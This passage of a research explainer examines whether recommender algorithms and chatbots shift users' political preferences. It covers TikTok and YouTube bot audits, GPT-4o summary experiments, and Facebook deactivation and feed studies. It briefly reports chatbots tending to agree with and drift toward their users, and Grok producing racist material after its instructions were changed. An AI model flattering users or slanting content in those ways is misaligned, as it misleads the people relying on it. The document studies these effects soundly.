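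The complaint model shows why the explanations are hard to separate, since the breakfast reader stays silent in all three of the following cases. If the council stops wasting money, she has nothing to complain about. If she comes to believe that a complaint has only a 2% chance of success, it is worth $2 to her, less than the $5 it costs. If she cares less about waste and values recovering the money at only $20, a complaint with the original 20% chance is worth $4, which is also less than it costs. Only the last case is preference drift in the strict sense.

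Researchers can separate the cases by holding the facts constant. They might ask residents whether they would sign for an inquiry if the council had lost $1 million and one signature were certain to start it. Contented people would then have a reason to sign, and resigned people would know that signing works, so a falling share of signers would point towards drift. But the question is hypothetical, and some people may be too resigned to believe that signing would work. People who have long been resigned may also become indifferent, as they stop wanting what they never expect to get.

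Comparing indicators that AI affects differently also helps. Chatbots make complaints and petitions much easier to write but do little to make protests easier to attend. If complaints rise while protests shrink, the rise is weak evidence that people want correction more than before.

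## Which way do recommenders and chatbots push their users?

Even a perfect survey would show only that people's preferences had changed. To connect the change to AI, researchers also need to know what the systems showed people and whether it favoured one side. They can find this out by auditing the systems, without asking people about their preferences. Many such audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users and record what the system serves them.

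### How a sock-puppet audit works

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok's main feed, the "For You" page, in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. The algorithm chooses nearly everything on that page, so users have less control over it than over most feeds. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure in detail.

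Every week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone and with a stated age between 22 and 24. They faked each phone's location to place it in a state they expected to vote Democratic (New York), vote Republican (Texas) or be closely contested (Georgia). In each state, they would train three of the week's accounts to look Democratic and three to look Republican. The remaining three, all in Georgia, had no political training.

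A program trained each account by playing up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither group of accounts would train on much more popular videos. After a day's pause, the program played ten videos an hour from the account's For You page for six days, each for up to ten seconds, and recorded what appeared.

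Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the account or the phone lost its connection. Of 567 runs, 323 met the researchers' standards, which included watching at least 150 recommended videos. If one account in a Democratic–Republican pair had watched more videos than the other, the researchers ignored the extra videos. This left more than 280,000 recommendations.

Three language models then classified each transcript, and a majority vote decided whether the video was political and whether it supported or attacked a party. On 500 transcripts that political science students had also labelled, the vote matched the students' labels for stance 96% of the time. Finally, the researchers compared the videos that the two groups of accounts had received.

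### What the 11.5% and 7.5% measure

Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. A video counts as favouring a side if it supports that party or attacks the other one.

Both figures appear to be percentage points, and they describe shares of the political videos rather than of the whole feed. Ibrahim and colleagues give each account a score between −1 and +1:

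score = share of political videos favouring Republicans − share favouring Democrats

If TikTok treated the two groups symmetrically, their average scores would add up to zero. The two gaps imply a sum of 0.115 + 0.075 = 0.19, close to the reported overall skew of 0.20.

The gap is much smaller as a share of all the videos the accounts saw. In New York, 51.6% of the political videos shown to Republican accounts favoured their own side, compared with 37.0% for Democratic accounts. (This 14.6-point gap is wider than the 11.5-point one, probably because it pools all the videos instead of averaging over weeks.) But Democratic accounts were shown more political videos. Among all videos with transcripts, 11.2% of those shown to Republican accounts and 9.8% of those shown to Democratic accounts favoured the account's own side, a gap of 1.4 points. The corresponding gap is 4.4 points in Georgia and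 4.7 in Texas.

The scores also show how far the feed followed its user. In Georgia, the average was +0.37 for Republican accounts, −0.13 for Democratic accounts and +0.05 for untrained ones. We can split the first two figures into a lean, which both groups share, and a response to the account's training:

lean = (0.37 − 0.13) ÷ 2 = 0.12

response = (0.37 + 0.13) ÷ 2 = 0.25

So the feed's response to the account's apparent politics was about twice as strong as its overall Republican lean. If people come to want what they are shown, an overall lean shifts the population's average preference, while a response to each user's politics pushes the two sides apart and may leave the average unchanged.

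Most of the lean came from attack videos. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, reports that anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. These percentages, too, seem to be shares of political videos. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) describes a study with a similar result on X.

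For the worry about political correction, the amount of politics in a feed may matter more than its slant. Of the transcribed videos shown to untrained accounts, 3.8% were political. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock puppets around the same election and found that TikTok rarely showed them news or politics. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received on average fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 other political videos per session. A feed like this could reduce the breakfast reader's interest in the council just by filling her time with other things, and an audit of partisan slant would record it as balanced.

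### Could popularity explain the skew?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok recommended more Republican videos simply because those videos were more popular. They built 48 models of a popularity-driven feed. Each model drew videos at random from those the accounts had already seen, with better odds for videos that scored higher on some measure, such as likes, shares or the channel's followers. Some models also gave better odds to recent videos. The models predicted skews between about −0.08 and +0.04, most of them slightly Democratic, compared with an observed skew of +0.20.

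TikTok also has data that outsiders can't see, so the researchers calculated how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole skew. Republican videos did slightly better on a combined measure of comments, likes, shares and plays. Their advantage on the hidden measure would have to be at least 9.4 times as large. The researchers consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. TikTok knows how long each person watches each video, and viewing time may not follow the same pattern as likes.

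The training videos are a more serious concern. The team acknowledges that its Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and its Democratic channels to officeholders. An algorithm may treat an account that watches speeches by members of Congress differently from one that watches influencers, regardless of party. Matching the channels on popularity does not remove this difference.

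Labelling errors are less likely to explain the result. If the language models mislabelled videos equally in both directions, the gap would mostly shrink. One-sided errors could create a gap, but they would have to be common. With New York's figures, mislabelling 5% of pro-Democratic videos as pro-Republican would add only about two points to each gap. The models also used only transcripts, which fewer than a quarter of the distinct videos had. The researchers had people watch a sample of the videos without transcripts and found less political content but a similar partisan mix.

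The puppets behaved unlike people. They watched every video for ten seconds, whereas a Democrat might swipe past an attack on Kamala Harris after one second, and TikTok might then show fewer attacks. They also had no friends to send them videos and no viewing history beyond their training. The audit therefore describes what TikTok shows in the first week to a new user who does not quickly skip unwelcome videos. *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports the researchers' caveats that long-standing users may have different experiences and that the study documented outcomes, not TikTok's intentions.

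As a check, the team surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the politics in their feed had become more agreeable over the year from March 2024. This fits the audit, but that year includes the months after Donald Trump's victory, when Republicans may have found politics more agreeable everywhere.

Asking real users what they see avoids some of these problems. For *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues had 366 people go through their own feeds and mark the videos they considered political, so the study needed neither puppets nor an automatic classifier. However, a real feed reflects both the algorithm and the user whose behavior trained it.

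### Separating the recommender from the user

NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* examined viewing histories that real users had shared before the 2024 election and found that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that collected the data, said it was an open question how much of the difference came from algorithms and how much from what people wanted.

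Researchers had argued for years about the same question on YouTube, which critics accused of leading viewers towards extremism. In 2023 the team that audited TikTok reported that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the US. The contrast with TikTok suggests that recommenders have no common political direction, although the two audits covered different years. Neither audit shows what people would have watched if they had ignored the recommendations, so neither establishes whether the recommendations made their viewing more partisan.

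Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 people, they took a sequence of 120 YouTube videos the person had watched. Four bots then watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot.

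After that the bots diverged. One continued with the person's own next 60 videos. The other three obeyed a rule, which was to watch the video at the top of the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The comparison between them gives the recommender's push:

push = partisanship of videos chosen by the rule − partisanship of videos the person chose

If the videos the breakfast reader chooses average 0.15 on a scale of partisanship and the bot's average 0.10, the push is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the recommendations are more moderate than her choices.

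On average, the recommendations pushed users toward more moderate videos. The effect was small for people who watched centrist channels and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. Homepage recommendations were more moderate than those in the sidebar. The effect did not change as the bots watched more recommended videos, which counts against the idea that each video leads to a slightly more extreme one. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the full sample, but the researchers deliberately chose 93 of their 125 people from that group because it was the one critics were worried about.

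In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right content after about 30 moderate videos, however long the bot had watched it. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long far-right viewing history.

These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm substantially. The bots also chose videos by rule, whereas a person can pick the most partisan of 30 suggestions. The greater problem for detecting drift is that the method uses a person's own choices as the baseline. If years of recommendations had already made someone want far-right videos, the method would count that as the person's own preference. Counterfactual bots can therefore show that YouTube is not pushing a viewer further today, but they cannot rule out that it helped form the viewer's taste.

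TikTok seems to adapt to its users very quickly. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) used bots with different interests to measure how fast the For You page changes. Videos that matched a bot's interest became much more common, typically within the first 200 videos. Someone who spends 15 seconds on each video would watch 200 videos in 50 minutes. The more a feed amplified an interest, the narrower its range of hashtags became.

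The bots' interests are fixed, so a change in interests cannot explain this narrowing. The same narrowing in human users' click records could be mistaken for preference drift.

### How to audit a chatbot

A chatbot has no feed to record, so auditors have to decide what to ask it. The simplest approach is a fixed questionnaire, in which the chatbot agrees or disagrees with statements such as "An outside auditor should check the council's accounts every year." The answers are easy to score and to compare between models. But few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and its answers may not predict how it handles ordinary requests. For example, a chatbot could give a neutral answer about auditors but leave a failed building project out of its summary when a user asks what happened at a council meeting.

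Realistic prompts are closer to what users see but harder to score, because the auditor needs a reference text. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia as the reference in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They asked GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to summarise events in American history without requesting any political angle. The summaries were accurate but tended to have a liberal framing. This pattern held for a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, and persisted when the researchers removed an instruction to write as a historian and teacher.

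As noted earlier, chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, but a single prompt can't show whether a chatbot adapts to its user. To measure this, an auditor can have a program play two residents who ask the same questions, one who supports the audit and one who opposes it. Suppose that on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour) the chatbot's replies average 0.6 for the supporter and −0.4 for the opponent. The calculation used for TikTok then gives a lean of 0.1 in favour of the audit and a response to the user of 0.5. A questionnaire that doesn't tell the chatbot a user's opinion would measure something like the lean but miss the larger response to the user.

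Such simulated conversations should run for many turns, since a chatbot that gives a balanced first reply may drift towards the user's view by the tenth. They have the same weakness as TikTok puppets, because the simulated resident keeps to a script. A real opponent of the audit might change sides halfway through, or get annoyed and stop. Developers can check their models against real conversations, which outsiders usually can't see, but they are judging their own products. Confidence in a measured slant should be higher when outsiders and developers get the same result.

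Any such result can also go out of date quickly if the developer changes the system. Shu and colleagues mention that the chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after its developer, xAI, changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims.

### Do slanted summaries change readers' views?

An audit measures exposure, which may not persuade anyone. One experiment on X, discussed earlier, did find that changing the feed shifted political attitudes. Shu and colleagues went beyond auditing chatbots and gave the chatbots' summaries to people.

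Researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Participants were randomly assigned to read Wikipedia text, GPT-4o's default summaries, or GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

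| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries, which nobody had asked to be slanted, thus had about half the effect of those written to be liberal. An effect of 0.14 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile. But the estimate is imprecise. If the four groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.27 SD.

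When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further statistical analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect within each group. The overall result is therefore less secure than its significance test suggests. The deliberately liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. If videos work the same way, the attacks that TikTok showed to Democratic accounts might have changed few Democrats' minds, but a short text about 1919 is a poor guide to the effects of a week of videos.

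The experiment shows that GPT-4o's text left readers with more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did. But Wikipedia also selects which facts to include, so the same difference could have arisen if its text had made readers more conservative while GPT-4o's had no effect. A group that read no summary would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) reports that Karell, a co-author of the experiment, thought the effect probably depended on using events that most people know little about. Well-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have produced no change. Someone who learns about an unfamiliar strike may update a belief about what strikes achieve, which changes a derived preference rather than a fundamental one. Karell suggested that modest effects could accumulate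 over many uses of a chatbot, but the experiment did not test this, because participants read only two summaries and gave their opinions straight afterwards.

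## What changes when people leave a social media platform?

Reading two summaries takes a few minutes, but many people use social media every day for years. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of use, but they can run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay people to stop for a few weeks and see what changes. If daily Facebook use sustains someone's political opinions, those opinions should start to change once the person stops using it.

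### How a deactivation experiment works

Researchers recruit users, often through invitations on the platform itself, and find out how much they would need to be paid to leave for a set time. Some studies reverse the random-price rule, so that a user names the lowest sum she would accept for a month without Facebook and leaves if the random offer is at least that high. Other studies offer a fixed sum and keep the people who accept it. The researchers then randomly choose some of the people willing to leave, pay them to do so, check that they stay away, and give everyone the same survey at the end.

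Checking whether participants actually cut down matters because people often fail to. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes trials that asked participants to keep their use under 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people in the time-limit groups who provided later data, only 10% managed this in even one week. Comparing such groups therefore reveals little about the effects of using less social media.

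Some people log in again even when they are paid to stay away. Researchers can correct for this with a simple division:

effect of leaving = gap between the groups' average answers ÷ share of normal use that the payment removed

In the 2020 experiment described below, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform on a given day, against roughly 15% of those paid to stay away. The payment therefore reduced use by about 83% ((0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90). A gap of 0.05 SD between the groups would imply an effect of about 0.06 SD (0.05 ÷ 0.83) for someone who left completely. This correction assumes that the payment affects people's answers only through their use of the platform.

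### A lower demand for Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The experiment began with 2,897 people. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised. Issue polarisation, the gap between the policy views of the two parties' supporters, fell by 0.10 SD. Affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

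The clearest evidence that people's wants had changed concerned Facebook itself. After the four weeks, people who had left valued Facebook less than those who had stayed, and they continued to use it less. Suppose the breakfast reader and her neighbour each want $80 to give up Facebook for a month. She leaves and he stays. Afterwards she would leave again for $60, while he still wants $80. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, a clear gap of this kind between the groups' averages is an effect of the time away.

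The reason the value fell is less clear. The breakfast reader may have discovered that she misses little when she is away, in which case her preference changed because her beliefs did. She may also have lost the habit of checking, or come to care less about what Facebook offers. The 2020 experiment gives some support to the first explanation, because people who left Facebook trusted political information from it slightly less afterwards, while their trust in Instagram did not change. Whatever the reason, using Facebook seems to help maintain demand for it. That is an effect of a platform on what its users want, though it concerns their demand for an app and not how they want to be governed.

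### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

The largest deactivation experiment took place two years later. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week. Meta deactivated the accounts and supplied usage records.

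Paying the comparison group to leave for a week gave both groups nearly the same experience of being in a study. This made it less likely that one group would drop out more often, or try harder to give the answers it thought the researchers wanted. But the experiment measures only the effect of the five extra weeks. If a week away changed people's opinions and the change lasted, it would appear in both groups and cancel out.

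The table gives the effects of leaving, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. The last row comes from a companion paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 SD (−0.069 to 0.003) | Interval from −0.028 to 0.050 SD |
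| Affective polarisation | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Issue polarisation | Interval within ±0.04 SD | Interval within ±0.04 SD |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Interval within ±0.04 SD | Interval within ±0.04 SD |
| Turnout | Interval within about ±1.6 points | Interval within about ±1.6 points |
| Vote for Trump (+1 Trump, −1 Biden, 0 other or none) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | Interval from −0.012 to 0.034 |
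| Emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |

After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, only three of these effects were statistically significant: the two falls in participation and the improvement in emotional state among people who left Facebook.

Participation is the closest measure of demand for political correction. It covered six activities, including attending a protest, signing an online petition and talking about politics. It fell mostly because people signed fewer petitions and posted less about politics online. In the complaint model from earlier, leaving Facebook makes such acts harder, since the breakfast reader no longer sees petitions with a button to sign them. She may sign fewer petitions while wanting reform as much as before. Turnout barely changed, even when the researchers checked it against official voting records. If using Facebook makes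 people sign and post more, its short-run effect on participation is the opposite of the feared one, in which the public slowly stops objecting.

The knowledge score combines two opposite changes. People who left Facebook became 0.098 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones. They also seemed slightly better, by 0.042 SD, at rejecting false stories circulating at the time, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

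### How firm is the zero for polarisation?

The intervals for issue polarisation lie well inside the 0.1 SD limit used earlier as an example of the smallest effect that matters, so they are evidence that five weeks away had little effect on the gap between the parties. The earlier fall of 0.10 SD in 2018 may have depended on the election. Matthew Gentzkow, who helped lead both experiments, suggests that presidential campaigns leave people so well informed that Facebook adds little (*Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute). The two studies also asked about different issues.

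However, a stable gap between Democrats and Republicans does not rule out a common shift, because both could move left by the same amount. Leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more polarised on the issues and strong Republicans less so, although the change among Republicans was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues note that this could mean both sides moved towards Democratic positions.

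The estimates for affective polarisation are less certain. It has grown in the US by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.031 SD equals about a year and a half of growth. That is small compared with four decades of growth but would be striking for five weeks, if it were real.

The effect on votes is uncertain for similar reasons. Among the participants, leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote by an estimated 1.16 percentage points, enough to matter in a close election. The p-value was 0.015 before correction for multiple tests and 0.076 after it, above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance. Several related measures moved in the same direction, which gives the result some support, though none did so significantly. But opinions of Trump fell by only 0.013 SD. Given how closely opinions and votes are related, a fall of that size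 would predict a change of about 0.008 on the vote scale, less than a third of the estimated 0.026. Even if the effect on votes is real, it might reflect new beliefs about the candidates rather than new preferences.

### Did people feel better?

Participants in the companion paper reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 SD after leaving Facebook, which is small compared with the 0.27 SD improvement from the average psychological intervention. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The group that left stood to receive an extra $125, which may have made their answers slightly more positive.

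The researchers also tested standard comparisons without random assignment on the same data. The resulting estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, so a researcher relying on them would not have known whether to adjust them up or down.

### Results from other countries

Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, had users in Bosnia and Herzegovina leave Facebook for a week around the commemoration of a genocide. The users' attitudes towards other ethnic groups became more negative, mainly among those whose offline contacts came mostly from one ethnic group. *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that those who left also knew less about the news and felt better. Ašimović interprets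 the change in attitudes to mean that leaving Facebook does little good where people have few chances for friendly offline contact with other groups.

*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the design in Cyprus and found no significant overall effect on these attitudes. In one subsample, the effect again depended on how mixed people's offline contacts were. This pattern is plausible because the effect of leaving must depend on what people do instead, but a one-week study in Bosnia is weak evidence for a general rule. The title of a French deactivation study, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, matches the American findings on both knowledge and well-being.

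Many people in Brazil rely too heavily on WhatsApp to leave it. Instead, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, asked a random group of users to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio, and not to open such files. The trial involved more than 700 people and lasted three weeks around the 2022 presidential election. According to CSMaP's *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, the group remembered seeing 0.38 SD fewer of the false rumours then circulating. On average, its members became no better at judging which stories were true, and neither polarisation nor well-being changed.

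A later, larger trial, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, asked people in Brazil, India and South Africa either to avoid media files on WhatsApp or to limit their use of the app to 10 minutes a day, for four weeks. Ventura and Tucker's *Deactivation Experiments* (2025), a presentation of the results from 2,220 participants, reports that well-being improved but political attitudes again did not change meaningfully. These WhatsApp trials are better evidence about the effects of political content than about the effects of recommenders, because people on WhatsApp mostly see what others choose to forward.

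Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) are running a much broader test, described in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*. They plan to study the effects of cutting social media use for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants in 23 countries. *Nature* accepted the plan before the main data collection, which reduces the risk that only striking findings are published. The researchers scheduled data collection throughout 2026, and no results appear to be out yet. They have withheld the results of pilots with 894 people so that others can predict the outcome first. The main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being, so the study may reveal little about the demand for political correction.

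### Leaving alone

All these experiments measure how leaving affects people who are willing to leave, while nearly everyone else stays on the platform. Few people volunteer. In 2020, Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in every 530 ended up in the final sample. The Bosnian study recruited 556 of the 365,599 people who saw its advertisements. Allcott and colleagues weighted their sample to match the platform's users in party, race, education and activity, but weighting can't make up for the absence of people who would not leave for $25 a week. If those people are the most attached to Facebook, they may also be the ones it has influenced most.

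People who leave one platform spend much of the freed time on others. Phone tracking in 2020 showed that leaving either platform added about eight minutes a day on other social apps, such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. For Instagram users, the extra time on other social and news apps equaled 57% of the time they would normally have spent on Instagram. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of other activities, some of which also involve recommenders. Leaving also removes friends' posts and advertisements along with the algorithm, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of ranking. Other 2020 experiments changed the feed while people stayed on the platform.

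How much money someone would demand to leave a platform also depends on whether other people stay. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied college students' use of TikTok and Instagram and found that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist. A user might demand $50 to leave while her friends stay, partly to make up for being left out, yet prefer that the platform close for everyone. A deactivation experiment can't show what she would want if her friends left too, and a few weeks away may not reverse the effects of years of use.

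### Giving up chatbots

No published trial appears to have paid people to give up chatbots and then measured their preferences. The closest is the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, in which participants install a tool that blocks AI during some phases of the study and visit a laboratory five times. Recruitment has closed, but there seem to be no published results. The stated outcomes are thinking, productivity, stress, fatigue and daily habits, not political or other preferences.

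A trial modelled on the Facebook experiments could ask what people would need to be paid to give up chatbots, before and after a month without them. It would be harder to verify that participants had stayed off chatbots, because no single company could close every account. Participants would also still read AI-written summaries in search results unless the researchers blocked them.

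## What did the 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram find?

The experiments that changed users' feeds and the 2020 deactivation study were part of the same project, a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. On Facebook, 14.6 million people received one, and 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomly gave some participants an altered feed, left the others with the usual one, and surveyed both groups after the election.

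Four of these experiments substantially changed what people saw. None of them detectably changed political polarisation.

| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on what people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Facebook posts from untrustworthy sources up 69% |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Political news down by more than half |
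| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded share of views down from 53.7% to 36.2% |
| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Facebook political adverts down from 23 a week to none |

### Newest posts first

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used both platforms much less as a result. The participants were heavy users to begin with. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), those who kept the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. If the average user's time is 1, the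 change cut time from 1.73 to 1.37:

fall in time spent = (1.73 − 1.37) ÷ 1.73 = 21%

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) says the chronological group spent 73% less time than the comparison group. This appears to be a mix-up with a different figure, as the comparison group spent 73% more time than the average user.

The new order made Facebook's feed more civil but less reliable. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2% of the feed to about 1.8%, while posts from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Political content rose by 15%, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Instagram's feed changed less, and uncivil posts there did not become less common.

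Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. People with the chronological Facebook feed liked fewer political posts and mentioned candidates less often, but they were no less likely to sign petitions or attend rallies, as Savchuk (2023) reports in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Someone with only the platform's records might have concluded that these users were losing interest in politics.

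### Fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources

A reshare passes on someone else's post, as when the breakfast reader's neighbour forwards a news story about the council to all his friends. Reshares can spread a post very widely, so critics blame them for spreading falsehood and outrage. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed reshares from people's Facebook feeds.

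Removing reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds cut political content by nearly 20% and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Time spent on Facebook fell by only about 5%. But reshares also carry a lot of reliable news, and participants without them knew less about current events. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of Facebook users in general.

Polarisation again showed no detectable change. Iyer reports that the same was true of confidence in political institutions, belief in the election's legitimacy, and political efficacy (people's sense that they can influence politics). These measures are more relevant than polarisation to the worry about political correction, since people who feel they have no influence have little reason to complain or petition. Three months with less than half the usual political news had no detectable effect on political efficacy, at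 least during an election that other media covered constantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that Facebook puts people in echo chambers. The experiment used Facebook's estimates of each user's politics, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and rated Pages and groups by the average score of their audiences. For about half the participants, Facebook then ranked everything from friends, Pages and groups on the user's own side lower. This included posts about holidays and pets, because even non-political posts can remind people which side they are on.

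On a typical day, participants with the usual feed saw 267 items, 143 of them from like-minded sources. Those with the altered feed saw 255, of which 92 were from like-minded sources. The like-minded share of the feed was 17.5 percentage points lower in the altered feed, with 10.3 points going to sources without a clear lean and 7.2 to sources on the opposing side.

People interacted less with like-minded content overall, since they saw less of it, but their likelihood of commenting on or resharing each like-minded post they did see rose by 0.13 SD. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithm can't fully counteract people's tendency to seek out agreeable material. Selection could also explain the increase, because the like-minded posts that stayed visible despite the demotion were probably the ones predicted to appeal most to each user. People could have responded to those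 posts more often without wanting like-minded content any more than before.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. They included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests.

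### No political adverts

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), is the most recent of the four. The project also produced the 2025 paper on deactivation and emotional state discussed earlier. From 24 September 2020, Meta replaced every political advert in some participants' feeds with a non-political one. The researchers had planned to continue into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped showing political adverts to anyone from 4 November, which ended the comparison after six weeks.

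Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week, nearly three times as many as the average American saw on television before the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections. But half of the group saw about nine a week or fewer, and the most heavily targeted 1% saw at least 175.

Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, participation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. One likely reason is that few adverts tried to change minds. Campaigns mostly addressed their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential adverts participants saw asked for donations, while 26% aimed to persuade.

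For a separate group on Facebook, researchers removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using lists of supporters, records of website visitors, or users who resembled them. In this group, votes moved towards Trump by 0.027 on a scale from −1 (Biden) to +1 (Trump). The p-value was 0.007 before correction for multiple tests and 0.158 after it. The shift is probably due to chance, because removing all political adverts, including the targeted ones, produced no such shift, and opinions of Trump did not move with the votes. The study also made 27 comparisons, covering nine main outcomes in each of three groups that lost some or all of their political adverts, so one or two would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance alone.

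Facebook adverts could be good value for a campaign even if their effect was too small to detect in this study's survey of tens of thousands of people. Allcott and colleagues calculated that their results are compatible with a gain of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent on adverts. An earlier estimate for television is about six votes per $1,000.

### How large an effect could the experiments have missed?

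The advert study's 95% confidence intervals exclude effects on polarisation above 0.043 SD. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as two years of the national growth in affective polarisation. It also excludes changes in turnout of more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper gives this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but no sample of this size could be so precise, so the figure must be a fraction.)

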